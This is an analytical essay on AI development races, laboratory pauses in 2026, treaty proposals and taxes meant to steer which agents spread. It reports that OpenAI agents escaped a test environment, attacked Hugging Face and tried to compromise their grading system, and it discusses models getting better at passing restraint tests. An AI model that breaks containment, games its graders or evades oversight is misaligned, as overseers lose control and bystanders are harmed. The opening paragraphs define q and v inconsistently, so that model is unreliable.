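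A simplified version with two projects at a time shows the main result. Ignore the running costs and suppose that an unsafe project is v times as fast and avoids disaster with probability q. If the prize is B and a safe project needs W rounds, the average rewards per round are:

- B/(2W) for each of two safe projects
- qvB/(2W) for each of two unsafe projects
- qvB/W for an unsafe project against a safe one, which gets nothing

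Suppose that skipping precautions makes a project q times as fast and leaves it with a probability v of avoiding disaster. Two safe projects do better than two unsafe ones if qv is less than 1. But if safe and unsafe projects are equally common at first, safety spreads only if qv is less than 1/3. If q is 1.5, for example, safety is better for both projects when the risk of disaster from skipping precautions is above 33 per cent, but it spreads only when the risk is above 78 per cent. Between those figures unsafe projects take over, though every project would do better if all were safe. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes this as the region that requires regulation, because safe behaviour is preferred but not selected.

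When the risks are lower, the projects benefit from haste, and a regulator who punished every unsafe project would hold back useful work. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that a regulator can avoid this by letting projects volunteer to follow safety rules and punishing unsafe behaviour only by those that have made the commitment. This can make the dangerous races much safer without over-regulating the harmless ones.

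In the baseline model, only the project that takes a risk bears it. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, 2020) models a disaster as more likely with each round in which the winner skipped precautions. In a race to form a singleton, a disaster would also harm billions of people who were not competing. Counting their losses would make safety the better choice at risks well below 33 per cent, but it would not make safety spread sooner, because projects copy what works for other projects.

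### Which AI systems a project keeps

A laboratory can select badly behaved AI systems without meaning to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it trains five candidates in each generation and builds the next generation from the one that speeds up its research most. Suppose also that restraint, meaning how reliably a candidate stays within its instructions, has a correlation of −0.1 with speeding up research. The chosen candidate is on average about 0.12 standard deviations less restrained than the group average. If each new generation fully inherits this difference and varies as much as the last, average restraint falls by about 1.2 standard deviations in ten generations.

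If the laboratory first discards the least restrained of the five systems and then picks the most useful of the other four, restraint rises by about 0.2 standard deviations a generation instead of falling. This assumes a perfect test of restraint. If the correlation between test results and true restraint is below about a third, restraint still falls, and it would fall faster if the systems became better at passing the test.

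OpenAI applied such a filter in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

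This is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes reject a capable system for its behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the systems that will build later ones, because a laboratory can use a model for research without releasing it. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The models that companies accept therefore have a growing influence on their successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

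Haste can produce bad behaviour in other ways. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei attributes some of Anthropic's incidents partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments. That is a fault in what the systems learned, rather than in which systems the company kept. Better filtering would address it regardless of who led the race.

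### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the model with public abilities, in which the leader chooses more safety the further it is ahead of the runner-up. Anthropic could still take other precautions, but it had made pausing, the one that would set it back most, depend on its position in the race.

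In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories described the same pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. They agreed on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic.

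The same month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for another 11 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

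These pauses partly support Amodei's view that care can help a company to compete. Together they lasted about 25 days, so poor containment slowed OpenAI down in the race. But the company kept releasing other products during the second pause, including GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, according to its own list of releases. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had not verified the company's repairs by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

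Precautions also use resources for as long as they are in place. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the models use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves about a sixth less computing for the models.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried about the Hugging Face attack and AI systems' growing role in building their successors. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits on AI progress, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful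 CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Amodei did not want China to overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. In the race model's terms, he has much more enmity towards some competitors than others. An agreement among American companies could reduce the pressure they put on one another without reducing the pressure from China. President Trump has also given that pressure as his reason for rejecting a slowdown.

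American companies may not even be legally free to agree among themselves to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as an illegal restriction of output or innovation. According to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*, a lawsuit in California already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of making one, and claims that it reduces the value of paid subscriptions. A company that slows down alone avoids this legal risk but loses ground to competitors that don't slow down.

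Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model on its own by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security was still not good enough. It is also moving staff from capabilities research to safety, though smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

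*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". He is right relative to recent leads, since the median lead on the Epoch index is only slightly longer than six weeks. The actual loss is probably less than six weeks because some research continues.

However, outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and the new date. It also notes that the company released two models on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading. The company told investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Embedded evaluators could eventually confirm such claims,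 but thezvi writes that the companies have not given them full employee access.

These events show that leading companies will accept delays of weeks, but not that a company would stay paused while a rival overtook it. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the same autumn, so each lost less ground than it would have by slowing down alone. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders also proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence should surpass people. A harder test would come if one company resumed at full speed and the other had to decide whether to follow.

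### Whether a winner could correct itself

Victory would remove the pressure that had made careful projects cut corners. Suppose the race leads all five projects in the first illustration to lower their care by 0.5 standard deviations. The same project wins, and its care is now on average 1.32 standard deviations below the pre-race norm. Once no rival can catch up, the winner can restore the 0.5 it gave up. But winning gives it no reason to make up the other 0.82, which it lacked from the start.

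A singleton would have to see that something was wrong before it could fix it. A project that took a 30 per cent risk of disaster and got lucky has the same clean record as a project that took no risk. The leaders of the risky project may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated and promote the people who ignored them.

The correction could also come too late. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, any disaster comes with the first powerful AI, so nobody gets a chance to learn from it. A winner that survived might still have rivals a few months behind, and might have to use its AI systems to secure its lead before anyone had inspected them properly.

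The AI systems would probably be the hardest part to correct. If they did most of the winner's research, people would need AI help to check that work, and the most capable helpers would be systems that the race had selected. The winner could keep models from before the competition became intense and use them as independent checks, though they might miss faults that a more capable system could hide. Outside evaluators could record which tests a laboratory skipped and which candidates it rejected. A waiting period before a new model works on its successor would also help, because it is easier to reject one faulty model than to trace its influence through ten generations.

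During a race, it is hard to tell whether a project would accept slower growth after winning for the sake of worthwhile lives, because a project with good aims might postpone them all until it had won, like Shulman's patient colonists. To prove its aims beforehand, it would have to accept limits that it could not remove after winning. For example, it could give an outside body the power to stop its training runs and enough control over its computing to enforce that decision.

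## Forming a singleton by treaty, joint project or shared rules

An outside body that could stop only one project's training runs would let the others win the race. Governments could sign a treaty giving such a body power over every project, build advanced AI together in a single project, or agree on common rules that every party has reason to enforce. Bostrom sees an advantage in acting early, because a singleton created before anyone has a decisive lead could spread the benefits more evenly than one set up by the winner. States that don't know who will win also have reason to insure themselves against losing. But the strongest states would have to agree to create an authority that could overrule them, and until it exists any state can refuse to take part.

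### What nuclear treaties achieved

The United States made an offer of this kind in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could lead to weapons, license all others and send inspectors anywhere. It would punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. Within the field of atomic energy, the authority would have come close to meeting Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

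Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and would work out controls afterwards. The Soviet government refused to give up its veto. It also objected that America's allies would dominate the proposed authority, and that foreign inspectors and managers would interfere in the Soviet economy. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent.

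Each side had asked the other to take the greater risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Each side also had good reason to mistrust the other. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and President Truman told Baruch not to give up the weapon until other countries could no longer arm against the United States. Changing the order of the steps might not have produced an agreement, but an AI treaty would face the same problem of who takes the risk first if one country was ahead.

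Bostrom calls the League of Nations and the United Nations the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government. The League, founded in 1920, needed unanimity for most decisions and had no army. The United States never joined. Japan left after the League condemned its seizure of Manchuria, and Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936 despite League sanctions, which did not cover oil.

The UN has stronger formal powers. Its Security Council can impose sanctions on a state or authorise war against it, as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. However, any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, and they include the United States and China, the two countries most able to build advanced AI. The UN also depends on its members for money and troops. It lacks both powers in Bostrom's definition, since it cannot put down a challenge from a great power or tax anyone.

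The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has done better with a narrower aim. It recognises five nuclear powers, and its roughly 185 other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine had them in 2025. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, then joined the treaty in 1991.

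The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason most of its members never built a bomb. Many either never wanted one or relied on American protection. The treaty also did much less to restrain the states that already had nuclear weapons. Those states promised to negotiate disarmament, but the world's stock of warheads grew from about 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. It later fell to about 12,000, largely after the Cold War ended. A similar AI treaty might stop dangerous development in 185 countries while competition continued among the few that lead in AI.

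### When cheating pays

A state that calculates its interests will keep to a treaty if

p × F > g

where p is the chance that others detect cheating, F is the penalty they then impose and g is the gain from cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating is worth 10 units and inspectors detect it a quarter of the time. The penalty must then be more than 40 units. If cheating is worth 1,000 units, it must be more than 4,000, which may be more than other states can impose without going to war.

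Other states also have to find the cheating before it succeeds, because nobody can punish a state that has gained a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a secret project. If the project takes a year, they have a 72 per cent chance of finding it in time. If better methods cut the work to three months, the chance falls to 27 per cent, and the penalty has to be about 2.6 times as large to deter cheating equally well. Faster AI development therefore makes a treaty harder to enforce, even if the inspectors are just as good.

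### A treaty to halt and a project to build

Researchers began drafting AI treaties modelled on nuclear ones several years ago. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Two later designs have opposite aims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of democracies build superintelligence together. The project would start with artificial general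 intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

| | Scher and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An executive council, at first only the United States and China | Member governments, with 52 per cent of the votes for the United States |
| Who verifies | Inspectors at data centres, a technical body, and each country's own intelligence services | The project, which must approve and oversee any outside training run above 10²⁷ operations |
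| What happens to a state that refuses | Export controls and sanctions, then disruption of its AI work | No AI-related trade, unless it stops training frontier models |

Under the MIRI draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any run above 10²² would need authorities' approval and monitoring. Several models from 2025 exceeded the upper limit. The coalition would find the world's existing AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites.

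These limits on chips would weaken every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Roughly calculated, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally able model in under six months. The draft therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence. The ban is the draft's most intrusive part, though Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

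Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone else caught up. Other states must therefore comply too, and they expect most to join under the influence of the two leaders. The draft allows countries to use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt AI work in states that hold out. The two founders would consent to this arrangement, but a small country that rejected it might face coercion from both.

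No one would have authority over the founders themselves. If China caught the United States cheating, it could impose sanctions or resume its own development, but it could not overrule the American government. The council would be the highest authority on AI only as long as both members wanted it to be, so it would not be a singleton, though it may be enough to halt AI development for a time.

Forethought's project could become a singleton. *AGI and World Government*, also by Forethought (2026), argues that whoever governs the first AGI project would by default control its AI systems and any systems those build. If progress became fast enough, the project could disarm every other power, and its governing board would in effect be a world government. A group of states would be harder to stop than a company or a single state because it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies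 and possibly the whole supply chain for advanced chips.

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because they are essential to making chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Each member's votes would depend on its share of the project's equity. The eight founders other than the United States would have 15 per cent between them, and other countries and companies could buy up to 23 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that comply, whether or not they join.

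The United States could make most decisions alone. Major ones, such as which principles the AI must follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. But the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix mentions only the two-thirds vote, and companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the two-thirds rule counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the vote, which under that draft would be enough to change the AI's principles by itself.

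Physical controls might protect the smaller members better than votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt its models' weights so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds of the founders. These controls would have to work even if the strongest member tried to get round them with the AI's help.

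Forethought models its proposed AGI project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. When Intelsat began in 1964, an American company held 61 per cent of it. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 allowed no member to cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, so the United States gave up its majority once others had become useful partners. Forethought hopes to repeat this with an interim treaty that members must replace within five years of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest. But a country that controlled superintelligence would need its partners much less than the United States needed other countries' telephone companies. The Soviet Union and its allies also set up a rival to Intelsat in 1971. The two satellite networks could operate side by side, but a rival AGI project would bring back the race that Forethought's project is meant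 to end.

Forethought recommends offering states outside the project a share of the profits, access to AI services and promises to respect their sovereignty, because they might otherwise steal the models or attack the data centres. The promises are the weak part of this offer, because outsiders have to believe them before the project succeeds, and afterwards the project could break them without fear of punishment. China would have to decide whether to trust nine countries with this power, much as Stalin had to decide whether to trust Baruch's authority.

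### Rules that enforce themselves

Bostrom's self-enforcing code, whose followers favour one another, would avoid the need to trust a central body. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation without a ruler, gives a condition for such a code to last.

Two parties repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. A party that defects while the other cooperates gets T, where T > R > P. Each party values a payoff in the next round δ times as much as the same payoff now. The discount factor δ reflects impatience and the chance that there will be no next round.

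Suppose each party cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Continued cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting brings T at once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). So cooperation is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 for T, R and P, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, so the code holds if each party values the next round at least half as much as this one.

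The length of a round matters as much as patience. If a round lasts as long as others take to notice cheating, a government that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year will keep the code when detection takes six years (0.9⁶ is 0.53) but not when it takes seven (0.9⁷ is 0.48).

This is the deterrence condition again, with the loss of future cooperation as the penalty. A defector gains T − R and loses δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) in later rounds. When δ is 0.9, the gain in the example is 2 and the loss is 18, so cooperation is the better choice if others notice more than one defection in nine. In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) says that repetition sustains cooperation only if the players are patient, the game never ends and everyone can observe every action. The last two requirements are too strict, because partial observation can be enough and the game can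 end as long as nobody knows when.

Dasdan also argues that AI is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were, partly because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate. The model supports his pessimism if one defection could win the whole contest, which is when a code would be most useful but also hardest to keep. When T is 21 instead of 5, δ must be at least 0.9. With yearly rounds and a 20 per cent chance each year that someone wins the race and ends the game, δ cannot be above 0.8, so the code fails.

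A code with many followers has to attract newcomers as well as keep its members. Suppose each state loses 3 units by following the code and gains 10 units from preferential treatment if all the states it deals with follow the code, and proportionally less if fewer do. A state then gains by joining once more than 30 per cent of the states it deals with belong. Below that level, members gain by leaving, so a founding group has to be large or willing to bear losses for a while. Forethought's offer to states that stop frontier training would create a similar incentive.

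The same incentive can produce two blocs. If a rival code works in the same way and each state does 80 per cent of its business within its own bloc, a member gains 8 − 3 = 5 units by staying and would lose 1 unit by switching. Both codes are then stable, and neither becomes universal. Selection could continue between the blocs unless the two codes shared the relevant rules. Stability in the model also doesn't depend on what the rules require, so a code that rewarded states for replacing people with more efficient machines could be just as stable as one that protected eudaemonic agents.

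### Diplomacy in 2026

The agreements of 2026 are far from creating a singleton by any of these routes. On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, so a company that breaks it risks little beyond its reputation. It also gives nobody authority over AI developers in other countries.

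American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for warnings about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the exchange, but it remains unconfirmed whether officials met that day.

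Trump and President Xi Jinping also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Without a text, the two governments have no agreed definition of human involvement, and neither can easily accuse the other of a breach.

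Neither government has handed over any power in these talks. An incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which helped two rivals avoid an accidental war and left both fully independent. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but that is a much smaller commitment than accepting foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

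The rivalry over chips continued during the same weeks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, and that China objected. That day a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. The ministry replied that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to Sina News' *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). China would probably make the same objection to Forethought's nine founders.

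The talks could still be useful as a first step. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions later, which they say is how arms control has usually developed. The incident channel and shared testing methods would fit that early stage. A written agreement letting each country inspect some of the other's data centres would be a clearer sign of movement towards a common authority.

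### The trend towards larger political units

Bostrom warns against judging the prospects of a singleton by current international affairs, because new technology may change the conditions that shape politics. He relies instead on the long historical trend towards wider coordination and political integration. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that there were about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC. There are about 200 today, so the number has halved every 260 years on average. At that rate, it would take another 2,000 years to reach one. Even if the trend is real and continues, it therefore gives little reason to expect a singleton in time to affect the development of AI.

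The trend has also partly reversed in the past century. The UN has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. The British Empire covered almost a quarter of the world's land around 1920, whereas Russia, the largest state today, covers about 11 per cent. International organisations and trade have grown over the same period, which supports Bostrom's claim about coordination. But more coordination among more states could lead to a dense network of agreements as easily as to a single authority.

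Many of the earlier mergers were conquests, so they are better evidence about the route through one power's dominance than about agreement. States that united voluntarily often feared a common enemy. The American states were worried about European powers in the 1780s, and Western European countries began to integrate under threat from the Soviet Union. A union of the whole world would have no outside enemy, unless people came to see AI itself as one. The European Union is the best recent example of states sharing power by consent, but its members still control their own armies and most taxes, and they can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

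Bostrom also thinks a catastrophe could speed up political union, and notes that the League and the UN both grew out of world wars. Those are only two cases, and neither produced a singleton. The First World War also destroyed the Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires, and the Second led to the Cold War and helped end European rule over much of Asia and Africa. The Baruch Plan came less than a year after Hiroshima but still failed. Covid-19 killed millions, but the World Health Organization's members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, which gives the organisation no power to impose lockdowns or other measures on them.

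After a disaster, governments may accept what they refused before, but only for a short time. Delegates in San Francisco finished the UN Charter in two months in 1945, but the great powers had already negotiated much of it during the war. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for a one-month American pause, triggered when AI reaches agreed levels of ability, during which countries would draft the treaties they need. A month is very little time to settle who inspects whom and who gives up what first. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt their agreement, but they want measures ready in case that changes.

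## Setting the rules that decide which AI systems spread

A singleton would still contain agents that spread at different speeds, whether it won the race or governments agreed to create it. Bostrom thinks it could protect eudaemonic agents in only two ways: by preventing non-eudaemonic variants from arising, or by changing the fitness function so that eudaemonic traits help agents spread. He rejects prevention as the main policy.

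### Preventing unwanted variants

Copying errors are relatively easy to prevent. Bostrom expects advanced societies to check each copy of a mind against the original before running it, and to encrypt the designs of self-replicating machines so that almost any random change would destroy them. But a perfect copy can still change as it learns, gains abilities or combines its modules with another mind's, and nobody can fully predict the results. To prevent such changes, a singleton might have to forbid individual enhancement, experiments and any reorganisation of society. Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

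Engineers who design bacteria for release into soil have a similar problem. They can build in a kill switch, but *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* warns that if a single gene controls it, bacteria that have lost the switch will almost certainly appear in a population the size of a field's. If each copy has a probability μ of losing a restriction, the chance that at least one of N copies loses it is

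1 − (1 − μ)ᴺ

If, for illustration, a restriction has a one-in-a-million chance (μ) of failing in each copy of an AI system, the chance of at least one failure among 10 million copies is over 99.99 per cent. With two independent restrictions of the same quality, the chance that both fail in at least one copy is about 1 in 100,000. However, an AI system that learned to tamper with its own restrictions would probably disable both, so the calculation for independent failures would no longer apply.

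Prevention would also come too late. Bostrom assumes that some people alive now would upload their minds, copy themselves many times and give up leisure if that helped them spread, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. The winner of an AI race would have the same difficulty with the systems that had helped it win, though it could retire software more easily than people if the software was not conscious. Bostrom still supports prevention as an extra measure against clear and specific harms, such as powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

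### Making valued traits pay

Bostrom argues that laws and institutions already help determine who counts as strong, so changing the fitness function does not mean propping up the weak. A singleton could ban some types of agent, tax them, limit what they may own, subsidise eudaemonic activities, or enforce property rights better.

He prefers taxes to bans for most purposes because outsourcing is often efficient. Suppose an upload could save 5, 20 and 60 units a year by outsourcing three tasks. A ban would forfeit all 85 units. With a tax of 30 units per task, the upload would outsource only the last one, keep half the saving and pay the other half into a fund for eudaemonic agents. It would keep doing the other two tasks itself, forgoing 25 units in savings.

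A tax is less suitable where a single case could be catastrophic, because the singleton cannot be sure how many agents will choose to pay it. Bostrom would ban the most dangerous types outright. One candidate for a ban is the "locust-like" agent described in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most rivals would accept a deal that spares both a wasteful race, but a locust has no use for the resources saved. A tax would slow a locust only if someone could collect it, and the locust would have no other goal to distract it from avoiding payment.

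Harmless non-eudaemonic agents could stay. Bostrom compares them to the other species that people benefit from, and objects only to those that reduce the total living space, or niche, open to eudaemonic agents. A mindless system that mined asteroids and sold the metal would probably pass this test, but one that bought up the computers on which conscious uploads run would not.

Limits on ownership could achieve much of this without a special tax. Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. A guard may watch over someone's children, but the parents' values decide what the work is for. If mindless systems could own nothing, their earnings would go to their owners, and eudaemonic agents could compete through the systems they owned. Selection would then act on the owners, favouring those who reinvested the most and spent the least on enjoyment. The rule would also be hard to defend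 for the workers in Bostrom's world of constant drudgery, because they are conscious and denying them property would be close to slavery.

### A tax that holds the shares steady

An illustration with invented numbers shows how large the tax would have to be. Productive agents' holdings grow by 20 per cent a year and eudaemonic agents' by 12 per cent, and x is the eudaemonic share of everything owned. The singleton taxes the productive agents' gains at a rate τ and pays the money to the eudaemonic agents. Productive holdings then grow by 0.20(1 − τ) and eudaemonic holdings by 0.12 + 0.20τ(1 − x)/x. The two are equal when

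τ = x(0.20 − 0.12)/0.20

If each group starts with 100 units, the productive agents gain 20 over the year and the eudaemonic agents gain 12. A 20 per cent tax on the productive agents' gain transfers 4 units to the eudaemonic agents, so both groups end the year with 116.

| Eudaemonic share | Tax on productive agents' gains | Yearly subsidy per 100 units that eudaemonic agents own | Total growth |
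|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 4.0 | 16% |
| 25% | 10% | 6.0 | 18% |
| 10% | 4% | 7.2 | 19.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 7.9 | 19.9% |

The tax does not reduce total growth in the first year, since an untaxed economy split in half would also grow by 16 per cent. After that, growth stays at 16 per cent, whereas without the tax it would climb towards 20 per cent as the productive agents took over.

As long as the tax money reaches the eudaemonic agents, an error in the tax rate changes the size of their share but not whether they survive. Suppose they start with half of everything, the productive agents' growth rises to 30 per cent and the tax stays at 20 per cent, which is now too low. The eudaemonic share then falls towards a third and stops there, because each member receives more as the group shrinks.

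Bostrom's stated goal is to maximise the total wealth of eudaemonic agents, which may require accepting a smaller share of all wealth. If the singleton collected no tax until their share had fallen from a half to a tenth, it would wait about 32 years. If it then held their share at a tenth, they would own less than under the half-and-half policy until about year 73, but more after that, because the economy would be growing faster. However, the other agents, who would own nine tenths of the wealth by the time the tax began, might refuse to pay it.

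The illustration assumes that taxed agents work as hard as before and that the recipients invest what they receive. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study a tax on autonomous AI systems that produce most of the economy's value and absorb a growing share of its resources. They treat it as a harvesting problem, in which society decides how much of the systems' capital to take now and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version, the best yearly tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent. If the capital grows by 20 per cent a year, this tax takes a fifth of the gains, the same as the tax that keeps the shares equal in the illustration. But in their model people consume the revenue. If eudaemonic agents likewise spent their whole subsidy, their holdings would still grow by only 12 per cent a year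 against the productive agents' 16, and their share would shrink. Korinek and Lockwood say that they do not analyse taxes meant to steer behaviour.

They do point to a source of revenue that doesn't discourage work. A tax on the rent from something in fixed supply, such as unimproved land, doesn't reduce the supply. A singleton that controlled territory could likewise charge for sunlight or orbits and use the revenue to fund the subsidy.

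### Who counts as eudaemonic

To apply separate tax codes, officials would have to know which agents are conscious and value some activities for their own sake. There is no generally accepted test for this in machines, so officials would probably base the taxes on something easier to measure.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes a ledger that divides the value of each task among human labour, software, robots, data and capital, without making algorithms legal persons. The ledger would show who did the work but not whether anyone enjoyed it, since it would record a happy, conscious AI only as software and exhausted people only as labour. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, and outlines a three-stage system of audits to enforce the tax. The tax is meant to limit AI's economic risks while people are still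 the main consumers. If used to direct evolution, it would favour the systems that did the most with the fewest tokens, whether or not they were conscious.

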